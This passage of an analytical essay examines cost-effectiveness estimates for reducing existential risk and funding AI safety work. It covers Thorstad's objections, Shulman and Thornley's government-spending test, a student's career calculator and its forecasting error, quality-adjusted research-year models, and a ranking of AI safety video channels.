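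Counting only present people does less damage to the case when the risk is higher. Lewis assumed a 1% chance of extinction per century and supposed that $1 billion a year would remove 1% of it. His simulation gave an average cost of $9,200 per life-year. The same model gave an average benefit of about 330,000 life-years for each $1 billion, which implies only $3,000 per life-year. The first average is higher because it gives great weight to cases where the money achieves almost nothing, and a donor who wants the most life-years for a fixed budget should use the second. Either figure is good value by the standards of health care in rich countries and poor value beside bed nets. (One commenter got $125 per life by supposing that $1 billion in total would remove 1% of a 10% risk from AI.)

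Beckstead, Singer and Wage reject the view that creating people cannot benefit them. Conceiving a child who will suffer and die young seems bad for the child. They argue that if existence can harm someone but never benefit them, having children would be wrong, since every birth carries some risk of a miserable life. A reader objected that people who are never conceived lose nothing. A person-affecting view could instead count everyone who will be alive when the disaster happens. But Carl Shulman replied to Lewis that almost any action changes which people are later born, so such a view would have to give weight to how many people there are, whoever they turn out to be.

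Discounting also reduces the value of the future. A steady stream of 10 billion life-years a year, discounted at rate d, has a total value of 10 billion ÷ d. At 5%, this is less than the life-years of people already alive. Economists discount money partly because it can earn a return, but discounting lives at 5% makes one life today worth about as much as 39 billion lives in 500 years. Millett and Snyder-Beattie note that most detailed philosophical work rejects giving future people less inherent value, but they also calculated a discounted version for policymakers who answer to living voters. With the survey's probabilities and a 5% rate, the cost was $1,300 to $52,000 per life-year. With their other two methods, it was at least $190,000, more than rich countries usually pay per life-year for health care.

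### Thorstad's objections

The $2.50 estimate also depends on the assumption that humanity will survive for 1.6 million years if no asteroid ends it this century. The philosopher David Thorstad challenged this kind of reasoning in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023).

One of his targets is a calculation by another philosopher, Nick Bostrom, that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives. Bostrom multiplied 10⁻⁸ by 10¹⁶ future lives, spread over a billion years. This works only if the reduction applies to the total risk over the whole billion years. To have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving that long, humanity would need to keep the risk below about two in a million in every century. Many people who make arguments like Bostrom's put the risk in this century alone at 15% to 20%. People today may be able to lower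 that figure, but they have much less control over risks a thousand centuries away.

Thorstad also objects that one program leaves all the other dangers in place. Suppose the total risk is r in every century. Humanity can then expect about 1 ÷ r more centuries, which is 5 if r is 20% and 100 if r is 1%. Matheny assumed 16,000. A century with 10 billion people contains 10¹² life-years, so

life-years gained = cut in this century's risk × 10¹² ÷ r

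With r at 20%, the cost per life-year of Matheny's system rises from $2.50 to $8,000. With r at 1%, it rises to $400.

Thorstad applied both corrections to the biosecurity estimate:

| Source of the probability | Original cost per life-year | 1% cut in every century, r = 20% | 1% cut in this century only, r = 20% | 1% cut in this century only, r = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | $0.13 to $5 | $50 to $2,000 | $250 to $10,000 | $25 to $500 |
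| Laboratory research | $31 to $1,600 | $12,500 to $625,000 | $63,000 to $3.1 million | $3,100 to $160,000 |
| Past attacks and wars | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 | $36,000 to $100,000 | $1,800 to $5,000 |

The survey row differs from the one Thorstad published because he took the survey's lowest probability to be 0.5%, while Millett and Snyder-Beattie had used 0.05%. The highest probability in the last column is 1%, since the biological risk can't exceed the total risk.

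Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health programs is about $100 per life-year. If the program cuts risk only in this century, biosecurity beats that benchmark only with the survey's higher probabilities and a total risk of 1%. With the corrections, each reduction in risk is also worth less in this model if the world is more dangerous, because humanity is likely to die out soon anyway. This reverses a common argument for funding extinction prevention, which often stresses how dangerous the world is.

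The main reply is that the risk need not stay constant. Ord and others think humanity is passing through a "time of perils", after which the risk will fall to a very low level and stay there. Even a small chance of this would restore much of the value. If there is a 1% chance that surviving this century leads to Matheny's 1.6 million years, his system costs about $250 per life-year, and with a 10% chance it costs about $25. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* starts from a possible future of 10⁵² people, in which case a far smaller chance would be enough.

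Thorstad accepts that the argument would work if the risk fell and stayed low, but doubts that this will happen, partly because thousands of later generations would each have to keep it low. The appeal to a lasting fall in risk is mathematically sound, but it makes the result depend almost entirely on the probability of a safe and very long future, which is even harder to check than the chance of an engineered plague.

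His third objection is to Matheny's assumption of 10 billion people in every generation. Birth rates are falling almost everywhere, and if they settle at 1.66 children per woman, Michael Geruso and Dean Spears project that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. That is around 2 trillion life-years, so Matheny's system would cost roughly $20,000 per life-year, assuming no background risk. According to Alexandrie and Eden's *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective?*, which Thorstad also cites, extinction might then matter only 10 to 100 times as much as wars and famines in the next few decades. Nobody can forecast birth rates over thousands of years, so both this projection and Matheny's constant 10 billion are uncertain.

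### What ordinary government rules would justify

Governments already have rules for deciding how much to spend on saving lives. In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley (2024) applied the US rules to disasters that would kill at least 5 billion people, and left out the distant future. Using Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they put the risk of such a disaster at about 1.85% per decade. They proposed a set of programs, including early detection of new diseases, arms control and AI safety research, that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.

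With a world population below 9 billion, each American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in such a disaster. The programs would therefore save about 181,500 American lives on average. US agencies value a life by what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death, and the Department of Transportation's lowest figure is $7 million. The benefit is then $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assumed that all of it comes after ten years and discounted it at 7% a year, the highest rate in the official guidance:

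$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion

About 80% of this, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive, so the programs pass the test even if nobody else is counted.

Shulman and Thornley see this as a better basis for policy than the value of future generations, which would justify almost any sacrifice. RealClearScience describes one calculation that values every present and future life at $50,000 and supports spending $750 trillion a year on asteroid defense, over nine times the world economy. Voters would never accept such a policy. Shulman and Thornley also criticize Matheny for counting the distant future and then comparing the result with thresholds that governments designed for ordinary spending. In their view, spending more than the standard rules allow would reduce risk only a little further, since the best programs would already have funding. Refuges for rebuilding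 civilization are an exception, because they save few people now alive. If Americans would each pay $5 a year for future generations, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges.

Most of the inputs in this calculation are cautious, but the 0.1-point cut in risk is a judgment. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine many worlds like ours and consider whether the programs would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They think 0.5 points is more realistic. If the true figure were 0.05 points, the benefit would be $323 billion and the programs would fail the test. A cut of 0.1 points removes about 5% of the risk, whereas Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that $250 billion would remove 1%. They were, however, considering diseases designed to kill everyone. In this calculation, a 1% cut would be worth about $120 billion.

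The case is firmer for pandemics because it doesn't require estimating the chance of an unprecedented disaster. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the US $16 trillion, and pandemics that severe have occurred about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% is therefore worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the proposed pandemic programs would cost.

The government's test is also much easier to pass than GiveWell's. If we count everyone in the world, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves at least 5 million lives for $400 billion, or up to $80,000 per life. That is well below the $7 million at which the agency values a life, but about 16 times the cost of averting a death with nets in Uganda. With a cut of 0.5 points, the cost would be up to $16,000 per life. Up to $10 billion of the $400 billion would go to AI safety and governance, but the 0.1-point estimate covers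 all the programs together.

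## Which inputs become guesses when the cause is AI

Shulman and Thornley's cut of 0.1 percentage points covered pandemics, nuclear war and AI together. A model of AI safety work alone, meaning research and policy to keep advanced AI systems from causing a disaster, has to estimate how likely such a disaster is and how much of that likelihood the work removes. An early project abstract published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technology, proposed to get these numbers from existing forecasts, the record of past predictions and the opinions of experts. Later models have had little else to use. The usual formula is

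risk removed = chance of catastrophe × reduction per doubling × log₂(1 + added effort ÷ existing effort)

The reduction per doubling is the share of the risk that disappears each time total safety work doubles. The logarithm gives the number of doublings. Going from 10,000 years of research to 20,000 is one doubling, while adding one year to 10,000 is about one seven-thousandth of a doubling. Each added year therefore reduces the risk by less as the field grows.

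### A career calculator from spring 2026

*What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hazem, 2026) applies this approach to one career. Hazem, a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, was choosing between AI safety research and starting a company to give away the profits. The calculation appeared in April on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism, the movement to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Hazem assumes that a safety career ends with the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do.

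| Input | Hazem's value | Where it came from | Nearest input for nets in Uganda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI catastrophe | 0.75% | Credited to a forecasting group | Yearly malaria death rate without nets, 0.64% |
| Reduction per doubling of research | 5% | A comment on an earlier post | Cut in malaria deaths from using a net, 51% |
| Existing effort | 15,000 research years | Counts of people in the field | Young children already under nets, 70% |
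| Added effort | 1.7 research years | Data on Norwegian academics and a forecast of AGI | Protection from $1 million, 89,000 child-years |
| Counterfactual share | 30% | Judgment | Share left after funging, 68% |
| People at stake | 90 billion, mostly not yet born | Birth rates and guesses about other risks | Young children covered, 45,000 |
| Chance of doing harm | Left out | None | Deaths from all causes in the trials |

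Multiplying the inputs gives

0.75% × 5% × log₂(1 + 1.7 ÷ 15,000) × 30% × 90 billion ≈ 1,650 lives

Hazem then asked how much someone would have to give to GiveWell's charities to save the same number of people. Hazem started from $4,000 per life and raised it to about $5,400, because advanced AI might soon make the donation redundant by ending poverty, or might kill a child the donation had saved. At those two prices, saving 1,650 lives would cost about $6.6 million and $8.9 million.

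Hazem reported $13.6 million and $18.4 million instead, the latter equal to $5.1 million for each of 3.6 working years. At $4,000 per life, $13.6 million corresponds to 3,400 lives, twice what the stated inputs give. Part of the gap may come from the reduction per doubling, which Hazem gave as 7% in a comment below the post. One of the post's sensitivity tests also fits 7% better. Hazem wrote that lowering the input to 3% brings the result down to $1 million a year, which is about right if the calculator started at 7% and still used the lower catastrophe risk from the previous test. But 7% yields only about 2,300 lives, and the post doesn't explain the rest of the gap.

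### The chance of a catastrophe

The 0.75% was a mistake. Hazem had credited it to Samotsvety (2022), a group of forecasters with strong track records. In May 2026 a member of the group pointed out that its published figure was 25%, 33 times as high, and that the lowest forecast from any member was 3%. Hazem could not work out where the 0.75% came from, but suspected a failure to double-check while using the AI model Claude to find sources. The forecast behind the 2033 date for AGI was also wrong. Hazem had dated it to January 2026, but Samotsvety's real forecast was three years older.

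With 25%, the stated inputs give about 55,000 lives, and the reported $5.1 million a year becomes about $170 million. By then the post had been online for almost six weeks, and several people who know the subject well had commented on it without noticing the error. The result gave them no reason to suspect one, because no observation fits 1,650 lives better than 55,000. The Samotsvety member caught the mistake by knowing the group's forecast, whereas simple division was enough to expose the error in GiveWell's table for Uganda.

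Hazem left the post up with a warning that other numbers were probably wrong too, and now endorses it only as an illustration of what skeptical assumptions imply. The member who found the errors, however, thought most of the other inputs looked reasonable and that the original result still worked as a conservative estimate.

Using 25% in the calculator also has problems. Samotsvety had asked about an AI takeover by 2100, which need not kill everyone. Its eleven forecasters gave estimates from 3% to 91.5%, and most had at least read the same report on the subject. The five who had not been deeply involved in effective altruism before joining had a combined forecast of 14%.

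Other forecasts are much lower. In a 2022 tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute, "superforecasters" (people with excellent records on ordinary forecasting questions) put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and specialists put it at 3%. In a later survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which Hazem also cites, the median estimate was 5% and the mean was about 9%.

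By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had done about equally well on them, so their records give no reason to prefer 0.38% to 3%. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, though, which may have made their risk forecasts too low, since forecasters now expect faster progress to be more dangerous.

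In a survey in May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked a panel for the chance that, by 2100, AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert estimate was 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and 10% if it progresses rapidly enough to match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by then.

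These surveys also differ in the events they cover. Some cover only extinction, some cover takeover, and the 2026 panel's question covers any AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. The probability and the loss in a model have to be for the same event. If a disaster kills a tenth of humanity and everyone else recovers, the loss is about 800 million people, less than a hundredth of Hazem's 90 billion. Putting the panel's 10% into the calculator without changing the number of people at stake could overstate the result a hundredfold.

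The forecasts here range from 0.38% to 25%, a factor of 66, compared with three for the malaria death rate in Uganda. The final result changes in proportion. Smaller disasters may eventually provide a partial check. The median expert on the 2026 panel gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. Checking such forecasts will show who is good at predicting AI accidents, but that skill may not carry over to predicting extinction.

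### How much of the risk research removes

Trials measured how far nets cut malaria, but nobody can compare worlds with and without AI safety research.

The 5% default in Hazem's calculator comes from a comment made four years earlier on Taylor (2022), *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety*. Taylor assumed that researchers together have a 10% chance of averting a disaster that would otherwise happen, and divided this by the number of people in the field. The commenter objected that this gives the average effect of a researcher, while a newcomer adds less than the average, because a field of 500 people probably has much more than half the chance of a field of 1,000. The commenter suggested spreading the effect over doublings of effort instead, and added that Taylor's results might be only a bit smaller if each doubling removed 5% to 10% of the risk. That range was an illustration,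 with no evidence behind it.

*Make your own cost-effectiveness Fermi estimates for one-off problems* offers a more explicit way to choose the number. The user picks a probability p of solving the problem by the time total work reaches some amount y, given that people have already done an amount z. If each doubling adds the same chance of success, then

chance of success per doubling = p ÷ log₂(y ÷ z)

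Suppose that solving the problem would remove the whole risk. A user who expects a 50% chance of success by the time the field has done 30 times as much work as now would estimate that each doubling of work removes about 10% of the risk on average. Someone who expects a 20% chance after 1,000 times as much work would estimate 2%, and someone who expects an 80% chance after ten times as much would estimate 24%. All three probabilities are within the range the guide recommends. The logarithm reduces the effect of errors in y, but the user still has to guess how hard an unsolved problem is.

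Another test of a value is what it implies about the whole field. If each doubling of research years removes 5% of the remaining risk, growth from 100 research years to 15,000 removes 31% of it, and growth from a single research year removes 51%. That is a lot to assume in a model meant for skeptics. Even at 3% per doubling, the field removes 20% or 34% of the risk, depending on the starting point, although Hazem described a value below 3% as a belief that the field is nearly useless.

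Direct guesses of the field's total effect vary even more. The low case in *Estimates of the Expected Utility Gain of AI Safety Research* is a 1% chance that the field reduces the final risk by 1%, and the middle case is a 50% chance of a 5% reduction, which is 250 times as large in expectation. Together with smaller differences in the number of researchers, the time they have and the life-years at stake, this raises the result from about 40 life-years saved per year of work to about a million. The calculation also applies these percentages directly to the life-years that extinction would destroy, without multiplying by a chance of extinction, so it in effect assumes that humanity will die out.

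The logarithm is also an assumption. *Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research*, an overview of several essays on such models, recommends it as a first approximation for a whole field, based on some examples. A second commenter on Taylor's table doubted that anyone could write down the true relationship between talent and results. A brilliant researcher might be unable to solve the problem alone but succeed with a whole organization. In that case, the formula overstates the value of the first few recruits and understates the value of those who complete the team.

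### The size of the field and one more person in it

The number of people in the field is the best documented of these inputs. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) puts it at about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with 600 in technical research and 500 in other work. The figure for 2022 was 400.

Deciding whose work counts is harder. *Estimates of the Expected Utility Gain of AI Safety Research* estimates that about 2,000 people work in the field. A reader asked whether most of them worked on product safety, which may have little to do with extinction. The author replied that anyone who thinks only 200 are doing something worthwhile should use 200. One more useful researcher would then enlarge the field by 0.5% instead of 0.05%.

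The formula also needs accumulated effort, which is harder to count than people. Hazem's 15,000 research years would take the 2025 field about 14 years, so the figure must include a lot of future work. AI tools complicate the count further. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) includes one forecaster's estimate that AI already makes software engineers at AI companies about twice as fast at coding. If all safety researchers, newcomers included, get the same speedup, a newcomer's share of current work stays the same. But once AI does most of the research, a count of human years will be a poor measure of total effort.

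To estimate one person's contribution, Hazem used a 1989 study of Norwegian universities in which the less productive half of the tenured faculty produced about 15% of the output. That is 0.30 times the average per person. A graduate's first two years count at that rate and the next two at 0.70:

2 × 0.30 + 1.6 × 0.70 ≈ 1.7 research years

The study measured the output of established academics in many subjects, which is at best a loose guide to how much a graduate lowers the risk from AI. Taylor instead argued that people who have not yet entered the field don't know how good they will be, so they should expect the average contribution, which a few exceptional researchers pull up. On that view, 3.6 years of work count as 3.6 research years, and the result roughly doubles. One reader thought people could predict their contribution more accurately than that, since someone with published research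 and a place in a top PhD program can expect to contribute more than someone without them.

A donor needs the cost of a research year instead. Hazem's other inputs imply that an average research year saves about 970 lives. If that year costs $200,000, a figure chosen only for illustration, each life costs around $200 to save, about a twentieth of the $4,000 Hazem used for GiveWell's charities. A commenter on the post noticed this and suggested that Hazem consider earning money to fund AI safety, because under this model giving far less than $1 million a year to it would beat giving $5 million to GiveWell. Someone who accepts the model therefore can't use the $5.1 million figure to decide whether to do safety work or fund it.

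### Who would have done the work anyway

If an equally good candidate would have taken the same job, a new researcher adds almost nothing by taking it, however valuable the work is. The only gain is the value of whatever the other candidate does instead.

For bed nets, GiveWell could at least look at the trials' control groups and at what other funders were paying for. Hazem found no measurements for AI safety and described the 30% as a judgment call.

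Hazem cited growth figures from MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers. Applications were growing by a factor of 1.8 a year, while the number of people working in research grew by a factor of 1.25. Hazem took this as a sign that newcomers are not fully replaceable. The figures could equally support the opposite conclusion, since having more applicants for each position makes any one of them easier to replace. Settling the question would require knowing how good the next-best applicants are. Taylor thought replaceability was a smaller worry in AI safety than in most fields, because the field had so much room to grow.

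Data are also scarce on people who try to enter the field and fail. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure-prone* argues that career advisers can honestly recommend a gamble that most people lose, because a few successes may be worth many failures. But without data on outcomes, nobody can tell whether the failure rate is too high. Hazem's calculator starts from someone who already has a job, so it leaves out the chance of never getting one.

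### How much time is left

For nets, the matching input is how long one lasts, which field studies measured. For AI safety it is the time until AGI.

In spring 2026, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date for it is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the superforecasters' median is 2047.

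*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives much shorter timelines, but for an earlier milestone, an AI so good at coding that a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to code. One of the forecasters gives this a 60% chance of happening by January 2030, provided that nothing, such as government intervention, slows progress.

Someone who graduates in May 2029 would have about 21 working years before the experts' median date. With Hazem's weights, that is 15.6 research years, nine times as many as in the original calculation. The result would rise less than ninefold, because the rest of the field would also have longer to work. On the shorter forecasts, the career might last only a few years.

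The date of AGI's arrival also affects which research is worth doing. In the Future of Life Institute's *Optimizing AI Safety Research*, Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, said that people have more influence over near-term scenarios because they can foresee them better. He added that work aimed at the distant future might turn out to be "completely confused". Researchers could spend years making one kind of AI system safe, and AGI could then arrive in another form. A model that values every year of research equally doesn't account for this risk.

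*The impact you might have working on AI safety* measures a career by how much it speeds up research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. In its simplest model, humanity survives if it solves alignment before AGI arrives. Suppose one career brings the solution forward by a day, at a time when AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any given year. The career prevents a disaster if AGI would have arrived during the day gained, and the chance of that is 10% ÷ 365, or about 1 in 3,650. Hazem's inputs give about 6 in 100 million for the same career, before the 30% share. Most of the difference arises because the simplest model treats AGI without a solution as certain disaster, while Hazem put the whole risk at 0.75%. *The impact you might have working on AI safety* calls the model's assumptions "very strong, and wrong" and says it is unclear which way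 better ones would move the result.

### Whether the work does harm

The trials of bed nets counted deaths from all causes, so their results already include any deaths the insecticide caused. No such test exists for AI safety work, which could raise the risk it is meant to lower. A reader of an earlier calculator, *Fermi estimation of the impact you might have working on AI*, asked its author to allow for this possibility. Michael Dickens called it the biggest thing missing from Hazem's model.

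Dickens believes that much past safety research did harm by making AI easier to commercialize, which sped up its development. A system that does what customers ask is easier to sell, and the revenue can pay for more powerful systems, which leaves less time to make those safe. He suspects that research on the flaws of current models may also crowd out safety work on far more capable ones, and would have preferred theoretical research with no direct commercial use. Eliezer Yudkowsky went further in another comment, arguing that even worthless research does harm, because it takes up attention and because researchers who exaggerate their results encourage false hope.

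A commenter on Taylor's table had already listed several other routes. Safety researchers have reasons to speak well of their field and employers, and their praise may reassure decision-makers too much. They may publish dangerous ideas because publishing helps their careers. Fixing small failures could also prevent the moderate disasters that would have pushed society to protect itself against larger ones. The same commenter quoted Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy, who had relayed a suggestion that worry about AI risk helped bring about the AI companies DeepMind and OpenAI. Berger did not say that the suggestion was right, or that the effect would be clearly bad if it was.

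Taylor replied that the harms would have to be very large to outweigh a reduction in a serious risk of extinction. That answers concerns about ordinary harms, such as wasted money, but not the harm Dickens raised. If safety work brings a catastrophe closer, the same 90 billion people are at stake, so the harm is multiplied by the same number as the benefit. A better answer is to compare the speedup with what would have happened otherwise. Companies had strong commercial reasons to make their systems follow instructions, so they might have developed the same techniques a little later without help from people worried about extinction, though how much later is also a guess.

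The 2026 panel's forecasts give a rough idea of how much acceleration could matter. The median expert's risk estimate was 8 percentage points higher with rapid progress than with slow progress. If the overall risk is 5% and each doubling of safety research cuts it by 5% of its value, one doubling lowers the risk by 0.25 percentage points. If the 8-point difference is due entirely to speed, that doubling would add about as much risk as it removed if it also made rapid progress about 3 percentage points more likely.

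In reply to Dickens, Hazem suggested a 90% chance that each doubling lowers the risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by 10%. The expected reduction is then 8%, a fifth less than if a 10% reduction were certain. Another commenter pointed to a model by Rethink Priorities, a research group, with less favorable default settings. Under these settings, a small AI safety project has a 96.4% chance of having no effect, and any effect it does have is 70% likely to be good. If good and bad effects are equally large, the bad ones cancel 43% of the expected benefit. If the bad ones are about 2.3 times as large, they cancel all of it.

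Dickens was not sure that such a term would help much. He thought that before starting a career in AI safety, people should be able to explain how earlier work did harm and how they would avoid repeating it. He considered this more important than adjusting the inputs. The explanation would depend on the kind of research, but a model of the average researcher can't distinguish between kinds. *Estimates of the Expected Utility Gain of AI Safety Research* also says that some people's work will probably do more harm than good, but that everyone seems to disagree about whose.

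## Estimates that stop at research years or minutes watched

Evaluators who can't estimate how much a year of safety research lowers the risk from AI can still count the years, and several have done so. They estimate an intermediate outcome, a measurable result that is supposed to lead to the intended benefit, and leave readers to decide what it is worth.

Health charities count intermediate outcomes too. GiveWell can convert nets into deaths averted because trials established the link, while its conversion of deworming pills into income depends mostly on an experiment in Busia, Kenya. Nobody has tested whether research years or minutes watched reduce the risk from AI.

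An evaluator can skip the last step when comparing programs that share it. If two courses train the same kind of researcher, the one that trains more per dollar is better, as long as such researchers do some good. But most programs reach different people and lead to different research, so someone has to decide how much one program's results are worth relative to another's.

### Quality-adjusted research years

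The most detailed attempt is a set of models built in 2023 for the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit that does research and runs programs to draw people into the field. Their unit is the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. One QARY is 2,000 hours of work done now by a research scientist of average ability for machine learning, at peak productivity. The topic must be as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to stop deliberately misleading inputs from fooling AI systems. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) gives the formula for one participant:

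QARYs = role × ability × sum over a career of (research time × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI)

A professor counts as ten scientists, and an engineer or a PhD student counts as a tenth of a scientist. Each further year of delay reduces the value of research by 20%, so a year of work done eight years from now, when an undergraduate might be finishing a PhD, counts for about a sixth as much as a year of work done today. The center discounts later research on the grounds that new research topics tend to grow exponentially, which gives the first people to work on them unusual influence.

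The center estimates each participant's QARYs with and without the program and takes the difference. In its simplest example, $200,000 supports ten undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a scientist and 58 years of work ahead. The example assumes that the program moves them from research irrelevant to safety to work on adversarial robustness. Each adds 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs, so the program yields 11.6 QARYs, or 58 QARYs per $1 million.

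The real programs change people much less than that. One was a contest to detect trojans (hidden triggers that make an AI model misbehave). The center gives trojan research a relevance of 10. It guessed that half the scientists, professors and PhD students who entered were already working on such topics, which made their average relevance 5.05. Its guess was that the contest raised this average to 5.15, and only the 0.10 difference counts as a lasting benefit.

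| Program | Cost | QARYs added | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, 10 days for selected high school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Funding a PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Funding a scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
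| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Trojan detection contest | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Conference workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Conference social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

### What puts a social 6,000 times above a fellowship

Most of the gap between the top and bottom of the table comes from differences in cost per person. The center's figures imply that Atlas, which also gave out scholarships, spent about $80,000 on each of roughly 110 students. The social, held at a leading machine learning conference, cost about $15 for each of some 310 guests, a rough count that included people who stayed for more than five minutes. The benefit per person is nearly the same, about 0.4 QARYs for an Atlas student and 0.5 for a guest.

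Half a research year is a lot to get from a party. The center's intermediate results show roughly where it comes from:

310 guests × 2.2 × 0.05 × 4.3 years ≈ 150 QARYs

The 2.2 is the average weight for a guest's role, which is above 1 because some guests were professors. The 4.3 is what remains of a 60-year career after the time discount, lower productivity at some ages and the chance of leaving AI. The 0.05 is a guess at how much the relevance of a guest's research rose. A reader of the code calculated that this was a 25% increase and asked where it came from. The center had relied on practitioners' impressions of how each program changed participants' research. It admitted that this was not a robust way to estimate such an important input, and recommended comparing participants' publications with those of a control group.

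Even a control group might not show whether the social was more cost-effective than funding a scientist. The social was so cheap that raising relevance by only 0.0003 would make the two equally cost-effective, and no study of 310 people could detect a change that small. The figure of 29,000 also can't be scaled up, because nobody could spend $1 million on socials at $15 a guest. The center acknowledges that socials scale less well than workshops or prizes.

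The estimates depend almost as much on relevance as on cost. The center modeled a hypothetical contest on making AI systems less inclined to seek power, a topic it gives a relevance of 100. With that relevance and $15,000 less in prize money, the estimate rises from 390 to 9,900 QARYs per $1 million. The center says plausible disagreements about relevance could change a program's estimated benefit a thousandfold.

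Timing mainly affects the comparison between students and professionals. The adjustments for timing, productivity and leaving the field cut the Atlas figure by a factor of about 70 and the figure for the social by a factor of 14. Some people think the best safety research can't be done until AI systems are more advanced. The center values each year's research 20% less than the previous year's. Someone who valued it 20% more would value work done eight years from now 26 times as highly as the center does.

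Readers of the student estimates were puzzled that one year of a scientist's pay apparently bought 84 years of research. The reply was that the center had assumed a scientist ten times as able as the average researcher, who moves from an irrelevant topic to one with a relevance of 10. That makes 100 QARYs, which discounting reduces to 84. Another reader then found that the published code set every ability level to 1, not 10. With a scientist of average ability, the figure would be 17 per $1 million, and the student group would go from slightly worse than funding a scientist to eight times better.

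The center also had a stake in the results, since it ran some of the programs and chose the relevance weights, though its own summer course ranked second to last. It could not discuss the Atlas inputs with that program's main organizers because they were too busy. The unit measures only research, so it excludes work by lobbyists or politicians.

### The price of a new researcher

A simpler approach is to count the people who enter the field. In *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, Holton and Yagudin (2024) did this for a program that puts newcomers into small research teams for a few weeks. The camp's organizers commissioned the assessment from Arb Research, a consultancy whose directors had attended the camp, though Holton, who led the investigation, had not.

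Holton and Yagudin looked up the publication records of 101 people from three online camps. Twenty-one had published nothing on AI before the camp and something afterwards, not counting the camp project itself. Excluding those with earlier research experience left eight who had plausibly changed career because of the camp. Holton and Yagudin settled on a rate of 5% to 10% of participants. A camp of 100 people costs $60,000 to $300,000, so each new researcher costs between $6,000 and $60,000, with middle estimates of $12,000 and $30,000. For comparison, the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for AI safety, was paying about $53,000 a year for people to train themselves as researchers.

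Eight identifiable people are better evidence than a guess about relevance, but there was no control group, and some of the eight might have entered the field anyway. The survey of past participants is less favorable. Four of the 24 who replied called the camp pivotal in their move to safety research. If it was pivotal for none of the 225 who didn't reply, the rate is 1.6% and a researcher costs $37,500 to $187,500. Holton and Yagudin thought this too pessimistic. They did not try to measure how good the new researchers' work was.

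In the comments, one of the evaluators converted the result into QARYs. At $30,000 per researcher and ten years of work each, $1 million buys 333 QARYs. A reader objected that with a 20% annual discount even an endless career is worth only five years, and that the center counts an engineer as a tenth of a scientist. The revised figure was about 75, and a three-year delay before the research starts would halve it. On this scale, the camp produces at least 40 times fewer QARYs per dollar than the conference workshop and several hundred times fewer than the social. The camp's estimate, the lowest of the three, is also the only one that started from a search for people whose careers had changed, a pattern the optimizer's curse would produce.

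### Minutes of video per dollar

In September 2025 Marcus Abramovitch, who recommends grants on the funding platform Manifund, ranked AI safety video channels with help from Austin Chen, who works there. Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, called this a first attempt at a "GiveWell for AI safety" and started with videos because their audiences are easy to measure. He used this formula:

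quality-adjusted minutes = views × video length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment

He took view counts and video lengths from YouTube and assumed people watch 33% of a video, unless the creator sent him better data. He counted the creators' unpaid time as a cost, valued at a market wage, and subtracted what they earned from advertising and sponsors.

The last three terms are the quality factors. The audience factor is 1 for a person chosen at random from the world's population and could reach a billion for the US president. Fidelity measures how well a video conveys an important message, compared with the average video by Robert Miles, an early and well-known maker of AI safety videos. Alignment runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the message matches what the rater wants people to hear.

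Abramovitch found that good channels produce 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. Paying people the world's average wage to watch would buy about 10 minutes per dollar, and YouTube advertising about 8, but neither figure includes a quality factor. Mox, a venue that used the data to propose a fellowship for video creators, estimated the yield without quality factors at about 120 minutes per dollar, which is about 15 times what advertising buys.

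Creators soon disputed the data in the comments on *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, the EA Forum version of the analysis. The analysis credited Miles with 31.6 million minutes watched. By his own records, the total was 46.4 million, or about 144 million counting his appearances on another channel. He had received about $300,000 in grants, but Abramovitch had put his costs at $1 million to allow for unpaid work. Miles calculated that correcting both figures would raise his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12 to 15.

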